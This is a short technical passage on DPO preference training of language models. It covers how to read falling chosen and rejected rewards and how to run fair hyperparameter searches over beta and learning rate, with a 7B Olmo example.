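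Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely, so a falling rejected reward is not a fault in itself. A sharp fall in the chosen reward is more worrying, especially if scores on held-out tasks also fall.

Once the tests pass, each method in a comparison needs the same number of trial values for $\beta$, centred on its own converted value, and the same search over learning rates. Tuning should use different data from the final evaluation. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, as it did for the mean-margin loss on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the search should continue beyond it.
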